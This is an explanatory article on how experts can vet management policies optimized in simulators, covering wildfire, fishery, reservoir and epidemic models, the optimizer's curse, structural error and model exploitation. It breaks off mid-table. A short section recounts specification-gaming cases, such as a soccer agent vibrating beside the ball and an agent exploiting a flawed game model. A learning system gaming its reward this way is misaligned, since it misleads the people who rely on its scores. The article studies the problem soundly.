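# How domain experts can vet policies optimized in simulators they cannot fully inspect

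## Policies, simulators and the reviewer's problem

People who manage forests, fisheries, reservoirs and epidemics repeatedly make the same kind of decision, under conditions that depend partly on their earlier decisions. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as which fires to fight, how many fish anglers may take, or how much water to release from a dam. Managers have traditionally written these rules themselves. They can now also build a computer model of the system, called a simulator, let an algorithm try many rules in it, and keep the one that scores highest. A domain expert, who knows the forest or fishery well but may never have read the simulator's code, then has to judge whether to trust that rule in the real system. This is difficult because a rule can score well either because it is good or because the simulator's errors favour it.

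### Lightning fires in the Deschutes National Forest

When lightning starts a fire in a US national forest, the manager must suppress it or let it burn. Suppression costs money immediately and leaves fuel on the ground for the next fire. A fire left alone produces smoke and may kill valuable timber, but it also clears undergrowth, so later fires in the same place tend to be smaller and cheaper to fight. The better choice depends on events decades away, which makes simulation attractive. *Allowing a wildfire to burn* (Houtman, Montgomery and colleagues, 2013) simulated 72,164 hectares of mostly pine forest in the Deschutes National Forest in Oregon and compared the two actions for 500 separate fires. *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017) used a later version of the simulator for a harder task, searching for the policy that does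 best over 100 years.

The state describes the system at the moment of decision. In McGregor and colleagues' wildfire problem, it is a map of about one million pixels with 13 variables each, together with the weather and the location of the lightning strike. The action is either to suppress the fire or to let it burn. The reward function turns the results into a number. Theirs has five components: firefighting costs, timber harvested, smoky days, and the vegetation's distance from two targets, one official and one that hikers and campers prefer. A rollout is one simulated history, in this case a century of lightning, decisions, fires and regrowth under a single policy. Because weather and lightning are random, rollouts of the same policy differ, so analysts average over many.

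Mathematicians call a problem of this shape a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the decision-maker picks an action, the action and chance together produce the next state, and a reward follows. "Markov" refers to a condition: the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the system got there. Anything in the past that matters must therefore be part of the state. In the Deschutes simulator a stand of trees moves to its next stage of growth only after enough years in the present one, so Houtman and colleagues had to keep count of those years. The aim is to find the policy π with the highest value:

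V(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, h is the number of steps, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over all rollouts that chance could produce.

The full simulator is the detailed program that generates the rollouts, and in this case it combines several older models. It draws lightning strikes from a map of past ignitions, and weather from 25 years of records at a nearby station. A fire-spread model called FARSITE calculates which pixels burn, and a statistical model estimates how long firefighters need to contain a fire. A tree-growth model, the Forest Vegetation Simulator, calculates regrowth. A harvest scheduler then picks pixels for logging, which changes the fuel available to the next fire.

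One such rollout takes up to 7 hours. The optimizer, the algorithm that searches for the policy with the highest simulated score, has to score many candidates. McGregor and colleagues averaged 30 rollouts for each, so a single candidate would have needed up to 210 hours of computing on the full simulator. They therefore searched with a surrogate, a faster approximation of the full simulator, which pieced together new histories from stored fragments of full-simulator runs. A companion paper, *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (McGregor, Houtman and colleagues, 2017), explains why they rejected two other routes. A new, faster simulator would have needed validation from scratch, which could easily have taken more time than the simulator saved. Fitting a set of equations to the full simulator's output would have been a major modelling project.

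### Where errors enter

The optimizer chooses a policy using only scores from the surrogate, which approximates the full simulator, which in turn approximates the world.

The most serious mismatch between the full simulator and the world is structural error, meaning a wrong or missing mechanism. The Deschutes simulator uses weather from 1985 to 2009, so its simulated century contains no further warming, although Houtman and colleagues cite projections that severe fire weather will become more common. Running more rollouts doesn't fix this omission. A mechanism can also be broadly right but use the wrong numbers. After a fire, the simulator treats burned land as unburnable for 20 years in dry ponderosa pine and for 50 years in lodgepole pine. Houtman and colleagues took these figures from published fire intervals and expert opinion, and said they might change them. The figures matter because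 the effect of one fire on later fires largely vanished after about 25 years in the simulations, a result that depends on how fast the fuel is assumed to return.

Coding bugs enter at the same link. McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, in *Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes*, report that large fires in their wildfire simulator did not spread east or south from where they ignited. This was unintended, and no one could have predicted it from fire ecology.

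The surrogate introduces approximation error, but the full simulator is also approximate in places, so the distinction between them is less clear than their names suggest. Running the tree-growth model at every step would have taken far too long, so Houtman and colleagues replaced it with a look-up table. The table has only four values for canopy cover, and its categories allow at most 9,600 combinations of vegetation and fuel. A policy can therefore agree perfectly with the full simulator and still be shaped partly by the coarseness of the table.

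The optimizer can fail too, either by settling on a mediocre policy or because it has a bug. It also keeps whichever candidate scores highest, so it tends to favour policies whose scores are too high by luck.

A wrong reward function can spoil the result even if every model in the chain is sound. The Deschutes studies show how much the reward function matters. In 2013 Houtman and colleagues estimated that letting a fire burn saved an average of $34 per hectare in later firefighting but lost about $250 per hectare in timber, so only 23 of the 500 fires were worth leaving alone. They described the timber figure as a rough upper bound that left out salvage logging. In 2017 McGregor and colleagues optimized a policy for a reward function meant to represent timber companies, and the best policy let most fires burn because simulated harvests rose as a result. The findings differ partly because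 of what the analysts chose to count and partly because of the harvest model, and a reviewer who saw only the final scores could not separate the two causes.

### What an expert cannot read, and what an expert can do

Nobody can check this chain by reading it from end to end. A single landscape has about 13 million values, and a rollout simulates how they change over a century. The component models come from forestry, fire science and economics, and few people know all three fields well. Reviewers who do not program cannot read the code. McGregor and colleagues write that a state space of this size makes it hard to see how any one assumption affects the outcome.

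Some newer simulator components are hard to interpret even for people who can inspect them. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Localized Wildfire Spread Based on Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) presents a surrogate model trained to imitate WRF-SFIRE, a physics-based model of fire and weather. The surrogate's fitted parameters have no meaning individually, so its developers tested it by varying the wind and other inputs and checking whether the predicted fire growth responded sensibly.

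A domain expert can work in the same way. People who know a system can often tell when a simulation of it has gone wrong, even without measurements to compare it with. Historical records offer a firmer test. Houtman and colleagues compared simulated fire weather with the record and found that the averages of two standard severity measures agreed to within one percentage point. An expert who cannot read the code can still ask for simulation runs, such as the current policy under the same weather or the optimized policy in an unusually dry decade.

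Historical records are most extensive for actions managers have actually taken. For most of the last century, managers of US national forests suppressed fires, but three of the four policies that McGregor and colleagues optimized let most fires burn. The historical evidence is therefore likely to be thinnest where the optimized policy differs most from past practice.

A policy that seems wrong intuitively needs an explanation, and sometimes there is a good one. Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2024), in *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, searched for rules to manage walleye, a freshwater fish, in the Canadian province of Alberta. When the reward counted only large trophy fish, the best rule scored about 30% higher than the alternatives. At high stock levels, though, it called for lighter fishing as the stock grew, which looks perverse. The simulated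 histories pointed to a reason. The rule spared the fish for some years after an unusually large number of young fish appeared, then harvested heavily once that generation reached trophy size.

### Four roles

McGregor and colleagues distinguish four roles in optimizing policies with simulators. Policy stakeholders, such as home owners in the modelled area, live with the results but take no part in the optimization. Domain experts are the authorities on the system being simulated, such as a US Forest Service land manager who writes rules for timber harvest and fire suppression. Software developers turn the experts' specifications into a working simulator. Optimization researchers run the search, and they usually have formal training in optimization but know little about the subject. In practice, one person may fill several roles, or a whole team may fill one.

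This division explains why faults survive. The researcher who runs the search may not notice that a fire has burned in an impossible shape. The land manager who would notice cannot fix the code and has to send a developer a bug report. Stakeholders may never see the reward function that is supposed to express their values. McGregor and colleagues wrote their four reward functions as approximations of what different groups want. The best policy for their "home owner", who cares only about clean air and recreation, suppressed about 80% of fires. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues also left stakeholder consultation out of their study and used simple stand-ins for well-known trade-offs. That is reasonable in research, but it becomes a problem if the policy goes forward and nobody revisits the choice.

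In the wildfire project, the forestry experts were co-authors and had helped build the simulator. An outside reviewer starts out knowing much less about it.

### Research or practice?

Reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy by trial and error, already has commercial uses. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, covers field deployments in recommendations, marketplaces, operations and physical systems, and warns that success depends on accurate simulators. The 2025 and 2026 work on fire, water, fisheries and epidemics is still mostly research.

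Slow simulators remain an obstacle for wildfire policies. *JaxWildfire* (Çakır, Darvariu and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that runs 6 to 35 times faster than existing software, and shows that an algorithm can learn suppression policies in it. *Spatiotemporal Wildfire Prediction and Reinforcement Learning for Helitack Suppression* (2026) describes a learned policy for firefighting helicopters, which visitors to a web page can watch running in simulation. Reservoirs serve mostly as test problems. *Gym4ReaL* (2025) includes a simulated dam for comparing learned release policies with simple rules, and *Boundary-aware Reinforcement Learning for Hypercube State Spaces via Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2026) tests a new learning method on a cascade of five reservoirs.

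Fisheries have the longest history with optimized rules. According to Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, nearly all the precautionary harvest rules in use worldwide derive from an older kind of optimization, done in simple ecological models. Fishery scientists also test rules by simulation, in a procedure called management strategy evaluation, but the analysts choose the candidate rules beforehand and no algorithm searches for others. Rules found by a wide search, like those for Alberta's walleye, are newer and confined to research.

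Researchers have done a good deal of this work on epidemic control since COVID-19. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) reviews 19 papers, in which an algorithm typically acts as the health authority in a simulated outbreak. The review also describes one deployed system, Eva, which allocated COVID-19 tests among travellers at 40 entry points to Greece. Eva used a bandit method, a simpler technique that learns from real test results as they arrive, so its record provides little evidence about policies learned in a simulator. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) reports that two learned rules would have reduced the load on England's intensive care units well below its historical level over 300 days. The researchers made that comparison in their own epidemic model, so any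 errors in the model also affect the result.

Often nobody knows how wrong such models can be. Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, point out that most earlier studies never compared their simulators with real epidemics. Chen and Zilka compared their own with recorded infections, and it matched them far more closely than the two other types of simulator they tried. Even so, the area under its infection curve differed from the recorded area by 29% for the United Kingdom and 91% for the United States.

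## How an optimizer turns simulator error into a high score

An optimizer selects the policy with the highest score, so errors like those in the epidemic models are more likely to have raised the chosen policy's score than lowered it. This bias makes the errors more harmful.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem in its simplest form. Suppose an analyst compares three options that are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. Each estimate alone is as likely to be too low as too high, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. An analyst who picks that option and believes its estimate will, on average, get 0.85 less than expected.

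The effect weakens when the options' true values differ more, because the best option then needs less luck to come first. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen one by 0.54 on average. If they lie three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper reported 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in its simulation, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, noticed.

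As an optimizer closes in on good policies, it usually compares many candidates whose true values are nearly equal. Chance differences in simulator error then have more influence on which one scores highest.

### A worked example

A policy search also tries far more than three options. Suppose the true values of candidate fishing rules average 50 points, with a standard deviation of 5. The simulated scores differ from the true values by errors with a standard deviation of 10. The table gives the average result of picking the rule with the highest simulated score.

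| Candidates tried | Score of the winner | True value of the winner | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 53 | 58 |
| 100 | 78 | 56 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 57 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 93 | 59 | 69 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 10,000 raises the winning score by 15 points but the winner's true value by only 3. The search helps, since the winner's true value of 59 is above the average of 50, but the score greatly overstates the gain.

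The scores vary for two reasons, real differences and errors, so their standard deviation is √(5² + 10²), or about 11.2. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a winning score of 78. For 10,000 draws the figure is about 3.85 standard deviations, which gives 93. A shrinkage formula then converts a score into an expected true value:

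expected true value = μ + b × (score − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here μ is the average true value, τ is the standard deviation of the true values and σ is the standard deviation of the errors. In the example, b is 25/125, or 0.2. A score of 78 is 28 points above average, and only a fifth of that, about 5.6 points, is real. If the errors were very small, b would be close to 1, and the analyst could take the score almost at face value.

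The exaggeration matters most when managers compare the optimized policy with a baseline. Suppose they know from decades of use that the current fishing rule has a true value of 58. The best of 100 candidates appears to beat it by 20 points but is really about 2 points worse. The baseline's score isn't similarly inflated, because nobody picked it from a hundred others for its score. McGregor and colleagues measured this kind of upward bias in their wildfire study.

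The formula assumes that true values and errors are normally distributed and independent of each other, and that the errors average zero and have the same spread for every candidate. The table also assumes that candidates are independent of one another. Real searches violate this because an optimizer tries many small variations on its best policies so far, and similar policies tend to share errors. Ten thousand such candidates therefore provide fewer separate chances for a lucky error than the table assumes. Assuming normally distributed errors can instead make the discount too small. If a coding bug occasionally adds an enormous bonus, an extreme score is more likely to come from the bug than from an extraordinary policy, and the analyst should discount it by much more than four fifths.

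Unequal errors can change which policy the analyst should choose. Suppose one policy scores 78 with an error of 10, and another, closer to past practice, scores 70 with an error of 2. The formula gives expected true values of about 56 and 67, so the lower-scoring policy is the better choice. With equal errors, the formula pulls every score towards the average but leaves the order unchanged. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about choosing among treatments in randomized experiments, therefore treats finding the best option and estimating its value as separate tasks, and notes that people need the estimate to justify using the option.

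An analyst can estimate μ and τ from the scores of all the candidates if the developers kept them. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for improving the written instructions given to language models, does this for its own test results. The true gains from individual changes had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, while the typical measurement error was 3.05 points. These figures give a b of about 0.28, so for a typical change, about 70% of any apparent advantage over the average was noise. The selected changes had a combined apparent gain of 29.4%, which the paper describes as optimistically biased.

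### Random and structural error

A reviewer also needs to know where the errors come from, because additional simulation removes only some of them.

Random error in a score comes from the particular rollouts used to compute it. One policy may have been scored on several wet summers and another on a run of droughts. Scoring the winning policy again on new, independent rollouts gives an unbiased estimate of its average score in the simulator, because the luck that helped it win doesn't carry over.

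Structural error, such as the missing warming in the Deschutes simulator, repeats in the fresh rollouts. If the omission adds the same amount to every policy's score, it doesn't affect which policy is chosen. But it usually helps some policies more than others, and the optimizer then selects for that advantage just as it selects for luck.

In the fishing example, suppose the error's standard deviation of 10 combines random error with a standard deviation of 8 and structural error with a standard deviation of 6 (variances add, and 64 + 36 = 100). The best of 100 candidates scores 78 during the search and about 64 on fresh rollouts, but its true value is still 56. The fresh rollouts remove 14 points of inflation and leave 8, which more rollouts in the same simulator cannot remove. Even with unlimited rollouts for every candidate from the start, the best of 10,000 would score about 80 and be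 worth about 62.

Shrinkage has the same limitation if the analyst estimates τ from the simulator's own output. Repeated runs show how much the policies' simulated values differ, but part of that difference is structural error. In the example, the analyst would find a standard deviation of 7.8 instead of 5, and the formula would lower the winning score only to 64, the same as the fresh runs. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a refined form of shrinkage reduced bias better than existing methods in evaluations at Meta Platforms, even when some of its assumptions were badly wrong. That success does not carry over to a simulator, because the company's randomized experiments measure the real system directly.

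Like structural error, a wrong parameter value persists when the analyst reruns the simulator, but field data can correct it. *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) makes a similar distinction for a simulation of two workers in Cairo who buy parts and build desk lamps under an AI manager's instructions. Some errors arose because the simulator departed from the facts it had, so collecting more facts would not have helped. Others came from small samples. For example, technicians had missed a promised time in 3 of 5 real cases, and Ahmed and Khalil calculated that they would need about 65 cases to know the rate to within 10 percentage points. The rest concerned shops and situations that nobody had observed, and none of their checks could measure those errors.

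### Why the search finds the places where the model is wrong

So far, each policy's error has been an independent random draw. Structural errors have a pattern across policies, which an optimizer can exploit to find policies that score too high.

Suppose a fishery's stock has stayed between 60% and 100% of the unfished level throughout its records. The simulator fits those data well, but below 30% it has to extrapolate and makes the stock recover too quickly. The current fishing rule never takes the stock that low, so its score is accurate. A candidate rule that occasionally does gets a larger catch and a rapid simulated recovery. The optimizer keeps that rule and tries variations on it. Those that fish below 30% more often score higher, and after enough rounds the highest-scoring policy depends on a recovery that the real stock may not make.

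Simulator errors that lower a policy's score are less visible. If the simulator makes recovery too slow at some stock level, policies that reach that level score badly and the search drops them. Managers may lose a good policy this way, but the error won't appear in the winning policy's rollouts. The errors in those rollouts will therefore mostly be ones that raise its score.

This is why a simulator's average accuracy reveals little about its accuracy under the chosen policy. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. Suppose the predictions are good in 99% of the situations on record and bad in the other 1%. A policy that spends half its time in the bad situations meets them 50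 times as often as they occur in the record. Dann and colleagues call the largest such ratio the coverage constant, and their guarantee on the accuracy of a policy's score weakens in proportion to it. If the policy reaches situations absent from the data, the ratio is infinite and there is no guarantee. Policies that let fires burn may come close to this in forests where managers have nearly always suppressed them.

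Ahmed and Khalil found a difference of this kind within a single simulator. They ran AI managers with and without a page of advice on where to buy parts. Among log entries that named a business, 75% named only businesses known from the real project when the manager had the advice, compared with 67% when it did not. Without it, the managers relied more on shops whose details the developers had drawn from plausible ranges, so their results depended more on the developers' guesses.

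Dann and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that has to cross a room through a small gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushes it down. They trained a simulator on random movements, which rarely reached the gap, and it predicted the wind there badly. They then built simulators of five simple machines from data that contained too few difficult situations, such as contact with the ground or a joint at its limit. They compared ordinary fitting with their own method, which seeks out the simulator's errors and collects more data there. On a pendulum, their method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in difficult situations from 0.178 to 0.081. A reviewer who looked only at the averages would have preferred the ordinary simulator, even though its error in difficult situations was more than twice as large.

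In a further experiment, policies trained entirely inside learned simulators were run in the original tasks. Policies from simulators made in the ordinary way failed in three of the four tasks, while those from simulators made with the error-seeking method came close to the best possible performance in all four.

The original tasks were computer programs, so Dann and colleagues could collect a million steps of data wherever their method required it. A fishery manager can't reduce a real stock to 20% a thousand times to see how it recovers. The method is more promising for finding where a surrogate differs from its full simulator, since developers can start the full simulator in almost any state if they have the computing time.

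### Small errors over long periods

Resource managers often plan for decades, and an error that is negligible in one year can dominate the result over a century. The simulation lemma, a basic result in reinforcement learning, limits how large the total effect can be. It compares the value of one policy in two models that have the same states and actions but slightly different rewards and probabilities. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version for rewards between 0 and 1:

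|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ εR / (1 − γ) + γεT / (2(1 − γ)²)

V(π) is the policy's value in reality and V̂(π) is its value in the simulator. εR is the largest error in the expected reward at any step. εT is the largest error in the next-state probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all possible next states. If the simulator wrongly moves 1% of the probability from one outcome to another, εT is 0.02. The discount factor γ sets the effective planning horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. If a step is a year and γ is 0.99, the horizon is about 100 years. Because the last term contains the square of the horizon, a horizon ten times longer multiplies the possible effect of a probability error by about a hundred.

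The original bound is too loose to be useful for long plans. With γ at 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100 points, and with εT at 0.02 the formula allows an error of 99. Lobel and Parr tightened it by tracking how much the real and simulated histories still overlap after each step, because histories that have separated can't separate again. Their bound for this case is about 50 points, and they prove that no smaller bound holds in general.

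An ordinary omission can cause an error of 50 points. Suppose a heavy fishing rule earns 1 point a year while the stock is healthy, but each year has a 1% chance of causing a permanent collapse, after which the rule earns nothing. A simulator that leaves out the collapse values the rule at 100 points, when its true value is about 50. Historical data would often fail to reveal the mistake. Even if managers had used this rule for 30 years, there would be a 74% chance that no collapse had yet occurred.

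The lemma also limits the harm from optimizing in the wrong model. The simulator may score the truly best policy too low and its own winner too high, each by no more than the bound, so the winner can be worse than the truly best policy by at most twice the bound. That is reassuring when the bound is small, but here it would be about 100 points, the entire range of possible values.

Ahmed and Khalil prove a version that is more useful to a reviewer, which weights each error by how often the policy reaches the situation where the error occurs. A simulator can therefore be poor in general and still adequate for a particular policy. They did not estimate the individual errors, so their result gives no numerical guarantee for their own simulator. A reviewer of a forest or fishery model would usually lack such estimates too.

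### Reversed rankings

Errors in a simulator's scores don't change which policy is chosen if the ranking is right. For example, a simulator that overrates every policy by 20 points still ranks the best one first. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines model exploitation by ranking. A simulator is exploitable if some policy scores strictly higher than another in the simulator but strictly lower in reality.

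An optimizer can exploit the simulator's error in the fishing example once there is a lighter rule to choose from. Suppose the lighter rule earns 0.7 points every year and never causes a collapse, so its value is 70 in both the simulator and reality. The optimizer will choose the heavy rule because it scores 100 in the simulator, even though its real value is only 50.

The paper proves that such a pair almost always exists when the set of policies is large. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, with every state reachable. It also assumes that the policies can vary continuously, for example by suppressing a type of fire with a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.61, and that neither the simulator nor reality gives every policy the same value. Under these conditions, the simulator must reverse at least one pair unless it ranks all the policies exactly as reality does. If the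 rankings differ, some small adjustment to a policy will raise its simulated value and lower its real one, so the policies before and after the adjustment are a reversed pair. The result still holds if the set contains only policies close to the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Any two different rankings disagree about some pair of policies, and the theorem mainly rules out the case where they differ only because one ranks two policies equally and the other doesn't. The reversed pair may be two policies nobody would consider, or two so similar that the choice between them doesn't matter. Managers typically choose between the current rule and one or two optimized ones, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that the simulator has reversed those. The paper proves no general result in either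 direction for a finite list of policies.

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance, ε. A reversal counts only if the simulator prefers one policy by more than ε and reality prefers the other by more than ε. The paper then calculates a safe horizon H, the longest effective planning period for which no such reversal can occur:

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

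Here δ is the largest share of probability that the simulator misplaces at any step, and rewards again lie between 0 and 1. If the simulator misplaces at most 1% and the manager will accept reversals of up to ε = 1 point, which is one year's maximum reward, the safe horizon is 11 years. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which gives 10 years. With the same tolerance, a 100-year horizon would require the simulator to misplace no more than about 0.01%.

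The two fishing rules show the effect of the horizon. With γ at 0.9 (equivalent to a horizon of 10 years), the simulator values the heavy rule at 10 points and the other at 7, while their true values are 9.2 and 7. The missing collapse still inflates the heavy rule's score, but the ranking is correct. But shortening the horizon does not always work, because the main benefit of letting a fire burn can be smaller fires decades later, and a ten-year plan would leave out most of that benefit.

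The safe horizon is a sufficient condition, so a simulator may rank the relevant policies correctly over a much longer period. Calculating it also requires δ, the worst error over every state and action, including those nobody has observed. A reviewer can use the formula to see how accurate a simulator would need to be for a 100-year plan, but can rarely use it to certify such a plan.

Dann and colleagues approach the problem by asking which policy the simulator misjudges most. They imagine an agent in the real system whose only reward, at each step, is the size of the simulator's prediction error there. Their theorem limits the error in any policy's value by the highest total this agent could collect:

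largest error in any policy's value ≤ γ × L × (highest total prediction error)

L measures how sharply a policy's simulated value can change when the state changes slightly, and the theorem requires an upper limit on L that holds for every policy. That limit may be very high in a system with thresholds. If a fish stock recovers at 21% of its unfished level and collapses at 19%, a small difference in state has a large effect on value, and the theorem's bound becomes too loose to help.

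If even this error-seeking agent could collect very little error, every policy's score would be nearly right. But large collected errors don't imply that any score is far off, because they might concern something that doesn't affect the reward, such as the exact position of smoke over an empty valley, or their effects might cancel. The theorem shows only that the search for prediction error limits the search for the worst policy, although Dann and colleagues call the two searches equivalent. Nor does it imply that an ordinary optimizer will choose the worst policy, since an optimizer maximizes reward and benefits only from errors that increase it.

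### A wrong model or a wrong reward function?

A policy can also score highly because the reward function rewards the wrong behavior. In one robot soccer case, the designers rewarded a learning agent for touching the ball, because possession is important in soccer. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known faults of this type to how designers construct the extra rewards they add to guide learning.

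*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on work by Ng and colleagues, gives a simple example. A cyclist loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 on reaching a goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each trip there and back gains a point, and an agent that never arrives can eventually collect more than 100. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle with a similar reward rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. The remedy, which Ng and colleagues proved correct, is to subtract the same 3 points for each move away from the goal. A trip there and back then loses 2 points, and the best policy is the same as it was without the extra reward.

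The soccer agent would have vibrated in the same way and earned the same reward on a perfectly simulated field. A discussion of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list of agents that exploit badly written goals, describes an agent that instead exploited errors in its simulator. It practised in a learned model of a video game where monsters shoot fireballs, and it found ways to move that stopped the monsters in the model from shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed. Avoiding fireballs was the right goal, but the moves worked only because the model was wrong.

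A faulty simulator and a faulty reward function can look identical to an outside reviewer. Suppose an optimized rule keeps a reservoir almost full at the start of the flood season. The reward function may leave out flood damage downstream, or the simulator may produce too few large storms. Either mistake would lead to the same rule and the same high score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that whenever a wrong model reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would reverse the same ranking in a perfect model. The ranking alone can therefore never prove that the model is at fault. However, some mistakes in a reward function have no equivalent in a wrong model.

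Results from the real reservoir would help distinguish an error in the model from an error in the reward function. If the model is wrong, the policy will earn less reward than the simulator predicted. If only the reward function is wrong, the policy will earn about as much as predicted, even though houses downstream flood. Before deployment, the reviewer can ask the developers to add flood damage to the reward function and optimize again, and separately to run the existing policy with larger storms. The people who live with the dam should decide how much flood damage counts, while a hydrologist can judge whether the storms are realistic.

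## What to ask for before the review, and why a readable policy helps

To tell a wrong model from a wrong reward function, a reviewer needs extra simulation runs and some knowledge of how the developers worked, and should ask for both before the review begins. Ayllón, Railsback and colleagues (2021), in *Keeping modelling notebooks with TRACE*, warn that modellers forget or lose the details of their simulation experiments, so they may be unable to answer a question asked a year later.

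### The request list

1. The reward function in words and units, with any outcomes that no score could justify.
2. The purpose of the simulator and the range of conditions that the developers used to fit and test it, and the same for any surrogate.
3. Known defects.
4. The number of candidate policies the optimizer scored, including those from abandoned attempts.
5. The scores of baseline policies in the same simulator.
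6. A way to request further runs, and the name of the person who will do them.

Describing the reward function in words exposes judgements that are easy to miss in a formula. *Pretty darn good control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) searched for fishing policies in ecosystems simulated over 200 years. A policy earned points for its total catch, but if any species nearly died out in year t, the simulation stopped and the policy lost 100/t points. The penalty was 10 points for a near-extinction in year 10, but only about half a point in year 190, roughly what the fleet would gain by catching an entire stock at the low end of its natural size. The policy also lost any later catches, but by year 190 only 10 years of fishing remained. A fishery manager can object to such a small penalty for late near-extinctions without reading any code.

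Some outcomes are unacceptable however well a policy scores. *Adaptive Preregistration for Modelling*, by Gould, Fraser and colleagues, gives ecologists a template for recording their plans in advance, which includes a question about outcomes that stakeholders would refuse, so that the model can treat them as constraints. A constraint rules out any policy that leads to such an outcome, whereas a larger catch can outweigh a penalty.

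A simulator built for one purpose may be useless for another. *Three questions to ask before using model outputs for decision support* (Grimm, Johnston and colleagues, 2020) suggests that decision-makers ask about a model's purpose, its organization and the evidence that it works. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, simple models showed that infections would rise more slowly if each patient infected fewer people, but not how much social distancing would reduce the number each patient infected. An optimizer run in such a model would still return a "best" distancing policy.

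The range of data used for fitting also matters for surrogates. McGregor and colleagues built theirs from runs of 360 wildfire policies, all based only on fire intensity and date. The policies they then optimized also used fuel load and expected storms. The surrogate could still give good estimates because it joined fragments of different runs, but a reviewer should know that it contained no complete run of a policy like the one under review.

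A list of known defects helps a reviewer decide which results to distrust. If large fires don't spread east, as once happened in the wildfire simulator, the reviewer can ask whether the policy's advantage depends on large fires. Developers should also say which parameters they adjusted to make the output match observations. Gould and colleagues note that adjusting more parameters increases the risk that a model fits for the wrong reasons.

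The more candidates a team tries, the more luck may have inflated the winning score, and published figures can understate how many were tried. In their study of Alberta's walleye, Montealegre-Mora and colleagues scored 70 settings of each simple harvest rule. No comparable count exists for the neural-network rules, because they changed continually during training, which lasted 6 million simulated years. The team also tried other network shapes and another learning algorithm, but left out the details because none did better. Leaving out such details is normal in research, but a reviewer needs to know about those attempts.

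Baselines should include current practice and the simplest alternatives, which a complicated policy has to beat. McGregor and colleagues found that when the reward has only one component, such as smoke or timber, the best policy tends to be suppressing every fire or letting every fire burn.

### ODD and TRACE

Ecological modellers may already have much of this information in an ODD (Overview, Design concepts and Details) document, a standard plain-language description of a simulation model. *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out its seven elements. The first gives the model's purpose and the real-world patterns it should reproduce, including important ones it failed to reproduce. The next three describe what the model contains, the order in which things happen and the ideas behind the design. The last three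 cover the starting conditions, the input data and the details of each submodel.

Most ODD descriptions run to 5 or 10 pages, though complex models can need more than 30. Grimm and colleagues warn that modellers tend to describe the model in their heads instead of the program they wrote. A reviewer can test for this by picking one mechanism from the description and asking for a run where its effect should be obvious.

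A TRACE document records how modellers developed and tested a model, including how they judged their data, checked their code, compared the output with observations and analysed the model's behaviour. Schmolke, Thorbek and colleagues proposed the format in *Ecological models supporting environmental decision making* (2010) to remedy poor modelling practice. They thought poor practice might persist because modellers had little incentive to improve and decision-makers were rarely involved. Grimm says in *A tiered guide to communicate modelling, not models* that a TRACE document is typically 20 to 30 pages long and that more than 95% of what modellers do remains undocumented. Ayllón and colleagues recommend that modellers spend about 15 minutes a day keeping a notebook that includes failed experiments. They particularly want modellers to record informal "playing with" a model, because it often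 leads to important design decisions.

Neither ODD nor TRACE was designed to document a search for policies. The ODD team considered adding a protocol for simulation experiments but decided that it could be as complex as ODD, and supplied only a possible template. TRACE covers the use of a model, but a developer could fill in its main headings without stating how many policies the optimizer scored or why the policy takes the form it does. A reviewer who receives both documents should still send the request list.

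### The wildfire decision tree

A reviewer can also read the policy itself if the developers choose a suitable form. McGregor and colleagues used a decision tree, in which every fire passes through four splits before reaching either "suppress" or "let burn".

| Level | What the split depends on | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether a storm is likely to put the fire out within 8 days | 1, fixed in advance |
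| 2 | How many of the roughly one million pixels have a high fuel load | 2, each from 0 to 1,000,000 |
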